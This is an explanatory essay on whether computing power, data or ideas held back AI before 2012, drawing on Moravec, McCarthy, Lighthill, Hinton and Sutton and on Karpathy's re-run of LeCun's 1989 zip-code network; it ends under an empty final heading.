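# Was computing power the binding constraint on AI before deep learning?

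## What it would mean for computing power to be the binding constraint

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, following a conversation or playing chess. The field took shape in the 1950s, and until about 2012 it fell far short of what its founders expected. Some people think the methods were sound but computers were too slow for them to succeed. Others think the field lacked ideas, data or written-down human knowledge, so faster computers would have made little difference.

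Neural networks, the family of programs behind most of today's AI, are the hardest case to explain, because researchers had the main parts early. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation, the method by which these networks learn, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. It dates the convolutional network, a design for images, to 1982, and its pairing with backpropagation, by Yann LeCun and colleagues, to 1989. Yet neural networks took over image recognition only in 2012, when a network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, reports that the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The question is how much of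 the twenty-three-year delay was due to a lack of compute, the amount of calculation available to an AI system or a research programme.

### Networks, training runs and FLOP

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. In image recognition, the bottom layer holds the pixels and the top layer gives a score for each possible label. Training sets the weights, also called parameters. The computer compares the network's output on labelled examples with the right answers, uses backpropagation to find how each weight should change to reduce the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. A convolutional network has fewer weights to set because it applies the same small filters at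 every position in the image.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) explains that the computation needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples. A network ten times larger, trained on ten times as many examples, needs about a hundred times the computation. Data and compute are therefore hard to separate, because a large collection of images is of little use to a group without the computing power to train on it.

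Researchers measure the amount of calculation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number it does each second. Two processors that each run at a trillion FLOP/s for five days (432,000 seconds) do about 860 quadrillion FLOP. A machine with a thousandth of their combined speed could do the same calculation, but it would take nearly fourteen years. The 860 quadrillion figure is an upper limit, because real programs rarely keep a processor fully busy.

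Compute usually means training compute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), but a research group also needs it for experiments. AlexNet's training run took five to six days on two GPUs (graphics processing units, chips built for video games that do many simple calculations at once). If each run takes six days, a group can try about sixty designs a year on one machine, or six on a machine ten times slower. These experiments may take most of a group's compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a press report for the same company and year that gives research only a third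 as much as training, so the split depends on what one counts.

After a system is developed, every query to it takes further compute. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design*, recalls a rough calculation at Google from the early 2010s. Running one improved speech recogniser on ordinary processors would have required doubling the number of computers in the company's data centres, assuming that people used it more because it worked better. There can therefore be enough compute to develop a method but not enough to deploy it.

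### A simple model of a binding constraint

Suppose that results in AI depend on compute, data and ideas, where "ideas" includes hand-coded knowledge. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would have raised results most while the others stayed fixed. Economists measure this effect with an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. This model is crude because ideas can't be counted the way FLOP can, and which input is binding may depend on the size of the increase.

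Much depends on whether one input can substitute for another. Suppose first that none can, so the result equals the smallest of the three inputs, each measured on a scale where 100 is enough for a good image recogniser. If an imaginary field has compute of 1, data of 10 and ideas of 50, its result is 1, and better ideas or more images won't change that. Ten times the compute raises the result to 10. Another tenfold increase does nothing, because data now set the limit. If the field then collects ten times as many images, the result rises to 50, where ideas set the limit. Compute was the binding constraint at the start, but more compute alone could not have raised the result above 10.

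Inputs can also replace each other in part. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for this case in their study of AI companies, and it carries over to history with compute (C) as one input and everything else (E) as the other. With equal weights it reads

R = (½C^r + ½E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 they cannot replace each other, and the smaller one determines the result. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × E. When σ is above 1, they replace each other readily. If both inputs start at 1, so does the result, and extra compute has the following effect.

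| Elasticity of substitution | Result with 10× compute | With 100× | With 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

At 0.5 the result can never pass 2, however fast the machines become. At 2 there is no ceiling.

The formula also shows that a scarce input need not be the binding one. Suppose compute is 1 and everything else is 100. If σ is 0.5, doubling compute raises the result by 98%, while doubling everything else raises it by half a percent. If σ is 2, doubling compute raises it by only 8%, while doubling everything else raises it by 89%. So to show that compute was the binding constraint in 1990, one must show both that computers were slow and that better ideas could not have made up for it.

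Better ideas can certainly make up for some of a shortage of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, find that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold saving each year for the whole process of building a model. How far ideas can replace compute is much less clear. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ between research compute and human labour from 27 observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and about zero when they counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. The result depends on the unit because the price of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose.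 Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Since σ is this uncertain even for companies whose spending is partly on record, a firm figure for the laboratories of 1975 is unlikely.

### How a thousandfold increase can look useless

The formula treats results as a quantity that rises smoothly, but people judging a research programme usually ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the method beats its rivals. If a neural network needs a million units of compute to overtake the best hand-designed program, and the field has one unit, the network will still lose after a thousandfold increase. An observer could reasonably conclude that faster machines don't help neural networks, but a second thousandfold increase would put the network ahead.

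Thompson and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how such a crossover can arise. The quantity to predict depended on 10 factors hidden among 1,000 candidates. An "expert" model, limited in advance to nine of the right factors and one wrong one, improved quickly and then stopped. A flexible model that included all 1,000 candidates began far behind. It needed 1,500 observations to match what a model with exactly the right ten factors achieved with 15. A technique that penalises needless factors cut the 1,500 to 175, and with enough data the flexible model overtook the expert one, but it needed far more calculation. The flexible model is loosely analogous to a neural network, and the expert model to a hand-designed program.

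By one measure that Thompson and colleagues cite, computer hardware improved about 50,000-fold in the decades after the 1960s, yet in 2009 researchers still found deep networks too slow for large-scale use. Returns can still be modest past the crossover. In their data on ImageNet systems, a thousandfold increase in compute is associated with a drop in the error rate of slightly more than half.

Anyone can use the threshold argument to defend any failed method by claiming that the threshold was just beyond the computers of the time. The argument is persuasive only when someone can estimate the threshold independently, for example by running the old method on a computer powerful enough to exceed it.

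### Three claims about compute

People who say that compute held AI back may mean different things. The "compute alone" claim is that the methods and data of the time would have produced the later results if researchers had only had more compute. If this is true, an old program re-run on a modern machine with its original data should come close to modern performance, and groups that got large machines early should have got the results early.

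The "compute among others" claim is that AI needed more compute but also needed other missing inputs. Hooker applies to computing what she calls the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that a single deficiency among several factors is enough to make an undertaking fail. AlexNet's creators similarly wrote, in a prologue they later added to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that deep networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". If this claim is right, an old program re-run with more compute should improve somewhat and then stall until the experimenter adds newer data or methods.

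Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, also call the hardware explanation incomplete. To it they add mistaken beliefs about training and the lack of many small engineering tricks. The missing tricks may have amounted to little information. The paper cites work by Arora and Zhang which takes the best practice of 2011 as given and uses 1,032 bits, about two lines of text, to specify everything else needed to train a 95%-accurate ImageNet model.

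Short instructions can still take a lot of computing power to find, though. The "compute behind the ideas" claim is that scarce compute also delayed the discovery of the missing ideas, because researchers could not test them or see that they mattered. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a modern example. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needs less compute than the older LSTM design to reach the same performance. Its advantage grows with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one and roughly 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. On a small enough machine, a researcher might see little reason to prefer it. The same paper finds no such growth for some other improvements, including the choice between two common training procedures.

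The model can represent this third claim if ideas depend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total effect by multiplying the elasticities along each chain of influences and adding up the separate chains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more compute raises results by 0.3% when ideas stay fixed, that 1% more ideas raises them by 0.5%, and that 1% more compute eventually leads researchers to 0.8% more ideas. By the definition above, ideas are the binding constraint, since 0.5 exceeds 0.3. But the full effect of compute is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.7. Two historians could accept all these numbers and still disagree about what held the field back, if only one of them counts the effect of compute on ideas.

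"Compute among others" and "compute behind the ideas" both predict a disappointing re-run, but they differ on timing. If the ideas depended on compute, they should have appeared soon after machines that could test them. Otherwise, they could just as well have appeared decades before those machines or long after.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Sometimes no machine anywhere was large enough, and only better engineering and time could help. Dean writes that computers in the late 1980s and early 1990s could train neural networks only on almost toy-sized problems. That may well be true of the computers most researchers used, but it doesn't settle whether the largest machines of the day could have done more.

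In other years a large enough machine existed, but no AI group could pay for it. What was missing then was money, or confidence that it would be well spent. Thompson and colleagues observe that for decades the computing power used by neural networks grew in step with hardware performance, so the cost of running them stayed roughly level. After 2012 the compute used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year, mostly because developers ran more machines for longer, going from two GPUs for five to six days in 2012 to about a thousand of Google's own AI chips for six days in 2019. Developers chose to spend that much, and at least some of the spending might have come sooner if anyone had expected the return.

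A machine can also be affordable and go unused, because it suits the wrong kind of calculation or because nobody notices that it suits the right one. Hooker describes the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of 1985, and Japan's Fifth Generation project as designed for logic programming and poorly matched to neural networks. GPUs were a consumer product that turned out to suit neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to pick out cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs. One could fairly call the failure to use GPUs earlier a shortage of ideas, since researchers had not thought of using them and lacked the software to do it.

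### What the evidence can settle

Researchers' testimony is evidence of which shortage they felt, and it is probably biased towards computing power. A researcher whose program takes a week to run will notice the slow machine but cannot notice an idea that nobody has had. Testimony is better evidence of what researchers tried and gave up.

Re-running an old network on modern hardware comes closest to an experiment. It tests the "compute alone" claim directly, because the experimenter can keep the old method and data and change only the compute. But it cannot show what the original researchers would have invented with a faster machine. Dating exercises estimate when a later training run first became possible by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP/s of earlier machines. The resulting date is a lower bound, because it assumes that somebody had the method, the data, the money and the wish to try.

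Where a method stayed much the same for decades, plotting performance against hardware speed shows fairly clearly how much speed contributed. Where methods also changed, the two effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues find that compute explains 43% of the variation in ImageNet results, and that a time trend, used as a proxy for better algorithms, explains another 12%. They estimate that three years of algorithmic improvement were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. A later estimate for language models, by Ho and colleagues, implies about a 22-fold increase over the same length of time. But Thompson and colleagues also suggest that finding better algorithms may itself have required more compute, in which case some of the 12% should be credited to compute.

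Some projects bought a great deal of computing power but failed to achieve AI. Such a failure is strong evidence against the view that only compute was missing if the machine was large enough and suited to a method that later worked. If the machine was too small or ran a different method, the failure shows only that this amount of compute, used in this way, was not enough.

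## What AI researchers themselves said about computing power

Before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, researchers who blamed slow machines could not yet know whether they were right. Afterward, researchers knew that neural networks trained with a lot of compute had worked, and this probably affected how they remembered their earlier troubles.

### The founders and Lighthill

In 1955 the founders of AI thought that programming was a bigger obstacle than computing power. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a funding request for a meeting the next summer, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they put most of the blame on "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". The roboticist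 Rodney Brooks presumes that McCarthy wrote the opening pages, which include this passage. The claim was closer to a guess than a finding, because nobody had much experience writing such programs in 1955.

Marvin Minsky, another of the signatories, had already built a neural network and turned away from the approach. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, describes the machine, which had about 400 vacuum tubes and 40 magnetic clutches that adjusted the strength of its connections. It could simulate a rat learning a maze, but it learned harder problems more slowly, sometimes did worse when he made the network larger, and on some problems seemed not to learn at all. This led him to work "from the top down", on explicit principles for solving problems. His observations were fair, but he could hardly have learned from a machine with a few dozen adjustable connections what a network with AlexNet's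 60 million would do.

In 1973 James Lighthill, a sceptic from outside the field, made a different argument, which would apply however fast computers became. Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, surveyed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed his survey with comments from four other scientists. McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject. Lighthill's best-known criticism was that AI programs worked on small problems but would not scale up to realistic ones because of what he called the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets longer.

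Suppose a planning program can choose among 10 actions at each step and must find a 20-step plan, so there are 10^20 possible plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs about three million years to check them all, and one a million times faster needs about three years. For a 26-step plan, the faster computer also needs about three million years. In general, a computer S times faster can search log S / log b steps further in the same time, where b is the number of choices at each step. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote a few years later that computers were getting ten times faster every five years. At that rate, the planning program can search one more step every five years.

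Now suppose someone finds a rule for discarding seven of the ten actions at each step without losing the good plans. That leaves 3^20 plans, or about 3.5 billion, which the original computer can check in an hour. For this program, one good rule helps far more than a millionfold increase in speed. Such rules may well exist for many problems. McCarthy (2007) observed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that people often solve problems of this type much faster than any general method can guarantee, though not in every case.

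Lighthill made a strong argument against trying to reach AI by blind search, which much of AI research relied on in 1973. But his argument applies only to methods that need many times more computation with every added step. The computation needed to train a neural network rises steeply with the network's size, but far more slowly than exponentially.

### Moravec's million-fold gap

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued that computers were about a million times too weak and that this was a reason for the field's disappointing progress. He began with the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what we see as a picture of a million points, renewed ten times a second. He took the part of the brain that handles vision to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He therefore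 supposed that it applies a thousand such operations to each picture. This gives

1,000,000 points × 1,000 operations × 10 pictures = 10 billion point-operations per second.

The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories at the time, needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, or about 6,250 point-operations per second. It was therefore about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this gap by a factor of ten, because a program need not apply every operation everywhere. He also made an estimate from the number of neurons in the brain and how often each can switch on or off, and again got a gap of about a million. In practice the gap was wider, since researchers shared a machine and wrote in convenient but slow programming languages. Moravec thought one user might get a thousandth of the machine's power.

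He compared the field to early aviation. Flight is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but with a strong enough engine even a shingle will fly, and engineers learn to refine wings after they have flown some bad ones. He drew two conclusions. The first, which is close to the "compute alone" claim, was that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and needed only machines powerful enough to run them. The second, an early version of the "compute behind the ideas" claim, was that faster machines would let researchers compare schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest better ideas.

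Moravec also thought he knew why his colleagues seldom mentioned the shortage. He believed that some hoped it would go away, some feared that admitting it would cost them funding, and some influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few laws to discover. He had a stake in the argument himself, since much of the essay is a design for a computer made of many linked processors, which he wrote that he could hardly wait to program.

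*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned reply from the same month, probably by McCarthy, since the file was in a directory with his initials. The commenter doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought present computers could achieve it if programmed well enough, and he called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

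He also proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 1,000 × 160 seconds, or about 44 hours, to do everything the visual system does to one picture, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force method for vision, he could demonstrate it on a single picture by letting the program run.

This is a good objection to the "compute alone" claim, and it shows that Moravec had no such method. It is much weaker against the claim that slow machines delayed the development of ideas. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each result can try only about 200 variations a year. A method that learns from examples also needs many pictures, and at 44 hours each, a single pass through a million would take about five thousand years.

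Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986. By his own later figures, a million dollars in 1990 bought about a billion instructions (basic steps such as adding two numbers) per second, roughly a thousandth of what he had said was necessary.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made a new estimate from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina seems to detect edges and movement at a million places, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

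1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

The last step is probably the weakest. Moravec put the retina at about 100 million neurons and the brain at about 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons gives 1 million MIPS, close to his 1976 figure, so the estimate changes a hundredfold depending on the measure used. He cited as support Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and said Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He gave no separate evidence for that fraction, so the agreement adds little support.

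His historical claim doesn't depend on these estimates. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1960s a few million dollars bought a good fraction of 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s 1 MIPS cost $100,000 on a VAX, a few years later it cost $10,000 on a Sun workstation, and by 1990 it cost $1,000 on a personal computer. AI groups used the gains to buy cheaper and more numerous machines instead of faster ones, partly because funds were short and partly from habit.

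If this is right, AI programs did not receive most of the improvement in hardware. That weakens the common argument that compute was unimportant because hardware improved enormously for decades and AI did not. But it also means that the shortage was partly a choice. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in an exchange with Moravec published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the rest? Computer chess came closest to that policy, because companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines.

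After 1990 the computing power available to individual AI programs rose quickly, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and Moravec thought the programs were improving as a result. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, using hand-made detectors for the parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs that learned letter shapes from examples replaced them. He expected learning of all kinds to matter more as computers became more powerful, because programs would have too many adjustable settings for a person to set by hand.

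He wrote this fourteen years before AlexNet, and it is probably the most impressive prediction on either side of the argument. But his evidence was only a correlation, and data grew along with computing power. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser he cited, learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

### McCarthy and Minsky keep to their view

In 2007 McCarthy was still unpersuaded. In his opinion, the computers of thirty years before, around the time of the 1976 exchange, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He also said that needing a great deal of computation to make a computer do a task as well as a person shows that its designers don't understand the task. He applied this to chess programs, which he thought used computation as a substitute for understanding.

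No success achieved with a large machine could refute this view, since a program that needs less computing power might always exist. AlexNet's two GPUs could do a few trillion FLOP/s between them, which is a few million times the speed of a 1-MIPS computer if we count one instruction as one FLOP. Better ideas would therefore have to reduce the computation needed by a factor of millions. A reduction that large may be possible. Ho and colleagues found that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and at that rate a millionfold reduction takes about thirteen years. But the savings may not continue that far, and researchers found the recent ones with the help of very large machines.

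Minsky's position was similar. He wrote in 1996 that computers were powerful enough to simulate artificial minds, provided that we could describe those minds clearly enough to program them. His statement deserves some extra weight because he had co-founded Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine supercomputer, and might have been expected to say that AI needed supercomputers. But he also said that AI only really began to grow in the 1960s, when faster machines with larger memories arrived.

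Marvin Minsky thought AI lacked a way to combine many methods in one system. In the 1960s he and Seymour Papert ran a project to build robots with eyes and hands. Some of their researchers tried to recognise objects by their edges and others by their surfaces, but no single method was ever dependable. In a November 2010 interview with NOVA, *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he blamed the slow progress on a shortage of research jobs and on colleagues who each hoped that one method, such as a new way to use statistics, would solve everything. Less than two years later, deep learning, a single statistical method, took over image recognition.

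In the 1998 exchange, Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought, when most intelligence is unconscious. In an undated essay, *ripples and puddles*, he granted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. A 1-MIPS computer receiving one megabyte a second can spend only one instruction on each byte, which is not enough even to compare it with its neighbours.

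McCarthy and Moravec worked on different problems, which may explain much of their disagreement. McCarthy worked mainly on logic and common sense, where a program handles few facts and the difficulty is knowing what to do with them. Moravec worked on robots that had to see. But even Moravec said in 1998 that intuition needs trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

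### Explanations after AlexNet

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, has given four reasons why earlier neural networks disappointed. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers also chose poor starting values for the weights and used the wrong non-linearity, the simple function inside each unit.

Hinton's list names four constraints, though people often quote it as evidence that compute was the problem. The two largest, data and computing power, are linked. If a dataset becomes a thousand times larger and the network grows in proportion, training takes a million times more computation, so the need for faster computers may largely have followed from the need for more data. Hinton did not say how much correcting one fault would have helped while the other three remained. If all four had to be corrected,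 a machine a million times faster would not have been enough in 1990.

Hinton's account also comes from someone whose method won, as does Dean's account of the toy problems of around 1990. Dean's recollection appears in a paper about chip design, which he wrote as a senior engineer at a company that makes AI chips. Both men may be right. But many other researchers must have blamed slow computers for failures that continued when computers got faster, and few people ask them for their recollections. Relying on the winners' accounts will make the shortage of compute seem a better explanation for failure than it usually was.

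Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made the best-known general case for compute in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtook them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed this pattern to the steady fall in the price of computation.

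His claim is only about which methods win as compute grows, and it is compatible with someone first having to invent those methods. He also chose his examples knowing that general methods had already won in those fields by 2019. Falling prices only partly explain what happened after 2012, since Thompson and colleagues found that developers got most of their extra compute by running more machines for longer.

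Brooks replied within days, in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He objected that human knowledge remained, but had moved into the design of the networks. A convolutional network can recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people built that ability in, so it does not have to learn it from data. He also pointed out that these systems needed far more examples than a person does, and that designers still had to choose a suitable network for each problem.

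Brooks has a strong point, at least on image recognition. The convolutional design came from people thinking about vision, and without it AlexNet would have needed many more parameters, and therefore more data and computation than its creators had. But this doesn't show that hand-built knowledge could have replaced the GPUs, because researchers had this knowledge for more than twenty years before they had enough computing power and data to make good use of it.

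## Old neural networks re-run on modern hardware

The best-known re-run of an old AI program on a modern computer is Andrej Karpathy's 2022 rebuild of a neural network that read handwritten US zip codes. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the original. Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote about his rebuild in a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. He believes the original was the first real-world use of a neural network in which backpropagation set every weight. In earlier networks, people had chosen some of the weights by hand.

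### Three days in 1989, ninety seconds in 2022

The digits came from zip codes on envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors separated the digits, and the researchers shrank each one to 16 by 16 grey pixels. They trained a convolutional network with about 1,000 units and only 9,760 parameters on 7,291 digits and kept another 2,007 for the test. Training made 23 passes through the data and took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. The network then misread 102 of the test digits, an error rate of 5.0%.

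Karpathy's figures make it possible to estimate how much calculation this was. The network needs about 64,000 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to process one image, and each counts as two FLOP. Backpropagation then works back through the network, which as a rule of thumb costs about twice as much again, so training takes three times the calculation of reading alone. This gives

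23 passes × 7,291 images = 167,693 presentations

167,693 × 64,000 × 2 × 3 ≈ 64 billion FLOP

64 billion FLOP ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 250,000 FLOP/s.

Karpathy's laptop, a fanless MacBook Air, finished the job in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The program still ran at only about 0.7 billion FLOP/s, a poor use of a modern chip. When he moved it to an A100, a data-centre GPU, it ran more slowly, most likely because the network was tiny and the program processed one image at a time. He thought processing all the images together would speed it up by another factor of 100.

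The rebuilt network misread 82 test digits, or 4.09%. *LeCun 1989 CNN*, an undated hobby project, repeats the experiment without any machine-learning software and gets 84 errors, or 4.19%, after 27 seconds of training. Training has therefore become almost 10,000 times faster, while the error rate has fallen by less than one percentage point.

A faster computer doing the same calculation only reaches the same answer sooner. The simplest way for the researchers to use the time saved would have been to train for longer, but Karpathy found that more passes through the same digits brought no substantial improvement. The original network already got all but 10 of its 7,291 training digits right, so it had almost nothing left to learn from them. The "compute alone" claim therefore fails for this network and this data.

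Even the small drop in error from 5.0% to 4.09% is probably due to easier pictures. Karpathy believed that the Buffalo digits no longer existed, so he used digits from MNIST, a later collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, shrunk to the same size. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the postal digits as "a fair bit harder" and notes that people cannot recognise some of them. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the group that built the network, gave one reason in the mid-1990s. They reported in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that the automatic cutting into single digits had mangled about 2% of the test set. A vertical piece of a 7, for example, could be labelled 7 but look exactly like a 1.

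The digits may not be lost, either. A Stanford web page offers a set from the AT&T group with exactly 7,291 training and 2,007 test images. These may differ slightly from the 1989 network's images because, according to Florida State University's description of the same set, the slanting digits have been straightened.

### Adding thirty-three years of ideas

Karpathy then kept the network's size and the number of training images fixed and added modern methods one at a time.

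He first changed the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the network is. The 1989 network had ten output units, one for each digit. Training pushed the correct digit's unit towards +1 and the others towards −1, and penalised the squared distance from those targets. The modern method turns the ten outputs into probabilities and penalises the network for giving the correct digit a low probability. The change removed every error on the training digits, but errors on the test digits rose slightly, to 87. The network was overfitting, meaning it had learned quirks of the training examples rather than features that carry over to new ones.

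Next he replaced the optimiser, the rule for turning backpropagation's results into changes in the weights. He had been using plain gradient descent, which multiplies every suggested change by the same small number. AdamW, a modern alternative, adjusts the step size for each weight using a running record kept for that weight. It also pulls all the weights gently towards zero, which discourages overfitting. Test errors fell to 72.

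The largest improvement came from shifting each training image by up to one pixel in any direction, so that the network rarely received the same picture twice. This acts like a larger dataset, so Karpathy increased the passes from 23 to 60, and errors fell to 43.

Finally he added dropout, which switches off random units at each training step (here a quarter of those feeding the largest layer) so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. He also replaced the S-shaped function inside each unit with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero. With 80 passes, errors fell to 32. ReLU alone had made no substantial difference in the original network.

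The last column of the table estimates how long each version would have taken on the 1989 workstation, assuming the time grows in proportion to the number of images processed. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with more data.

| Version | Passes | Test errors | Error rate | Days on the SUN-4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 23 | 102 | 5.00% | 3 |
| Rebuilt, with MNIST digits | 23 | 82 | 4.09% | 3 |
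| + new loss function | 23 | 87 | 4.38% | 3 |
| + new optimiser | 23 | 72 | 3.59% | 3 |
| + shifted images | 60 | 43 | 2.19% | 8 |
| + dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 | 1.59% | 10 |
| Rebuilt, with 50,000 digits | 100 | 54 | 2.74% | 89 |
| Modern methods, with 50,000 digits | 80 (assumed) | 24 | 1.25% | 72 |

Karpathy himself estimates almost 12 days for the version with dropout, since he counts the extra training as nearly a fourfold increase. Either way, better methods cut the errors by about 60% on a machine no faster than the original, so a group that had known these methods in 1989 could have used them.

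With about 80 errors in 2,007 images, chance alone could shift the count by about nine, so Karpathy's first two changes show little by themselves. He mentions no separate images for choosing between changes, and choosing by the test score makes the result look better than it is. The last change takes the error rate below 2%, which is about the share of mangled digits in the real postal test set. A network could hardly have reached that rate on those Buffalo digits, for which the Stanford page describes 2.5% as excellent.

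The undated hobby notebook *LeNet-1 with Keras (and PyTorch)* is a useful check because it uses the genuine postal digits. Its network has about 47,000 weights, almost five times as many as the original, and uses a modern loss function, a modern optimiser and ReLU, but not shifted images or dropout. It misread 85 test digits (4.24%), compared with 102 in 1989. By the end of training it classified more than 99.9% of the training digits correctly, so the larger network and better optimisation had mostly improved memorisation. This is only one run, but it suggests that methods for reducing overfitting produced most of the improvement in Karpathy's version.

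An improvement of a few percentage points matters more for reading a whole zip code than for reading one digit. A program that misreads a fraction e of single digits makes at least one mistake in a fraction 1 − (1 − e)^5 of five-digit codes. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) uses this formula with the caveat that it holds only if the digits come from the same mix as the test set and are equally hard. Real zip codes contain more 0s, 3s, 4s and 5s than MNIST does. Roughly, a 5% digit error rate means misreading 23% of zip codes, and a 1.59% rate means misreading 8%.

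The group's own remedy in 1989 was to have a person read the digits the network classified with the least confidence. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), a second paper by LeCun, Boser and colleagues, reports that setting aside 9% of handwritten digits this way left an error rate of 1% on the rest. By the same formula, though, about 38% of zip codes would have contained at least one digit for a person to read.

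### What slow experiments cost

The five rebuilt versions up to dropout took 209 passes through the training digits in total, equivalent to about 27 days on the SUN-4/260 or about 14 minutes on Karpathy's laptop. Twenty-seven days is not long for an industrial laboratory, so it is hard to argue that hardware made these particular ideas unreachable.

But Karpathy knew which ideas to try. Researchers in 1989 would have had to find them among many that failed, and at a week per attempt, one workstation could test about fifty ideas a year. Faster machines would surely have helped with that search, though the re-run can't show how much.

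Some modern changes did not help. Karpathy built a miniature transformer for images with about as many parameters and as much calculation as the 1989 network, but it could not match the convolutional network. He also noted that many other modern inventions, such as methods for stabilising training in networks with many layers, matter only in much larger networks. These findings fit the "compute behind the ideas" claim for some ideas, such as transformers, but not for others, such as shifted images.

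### More examples

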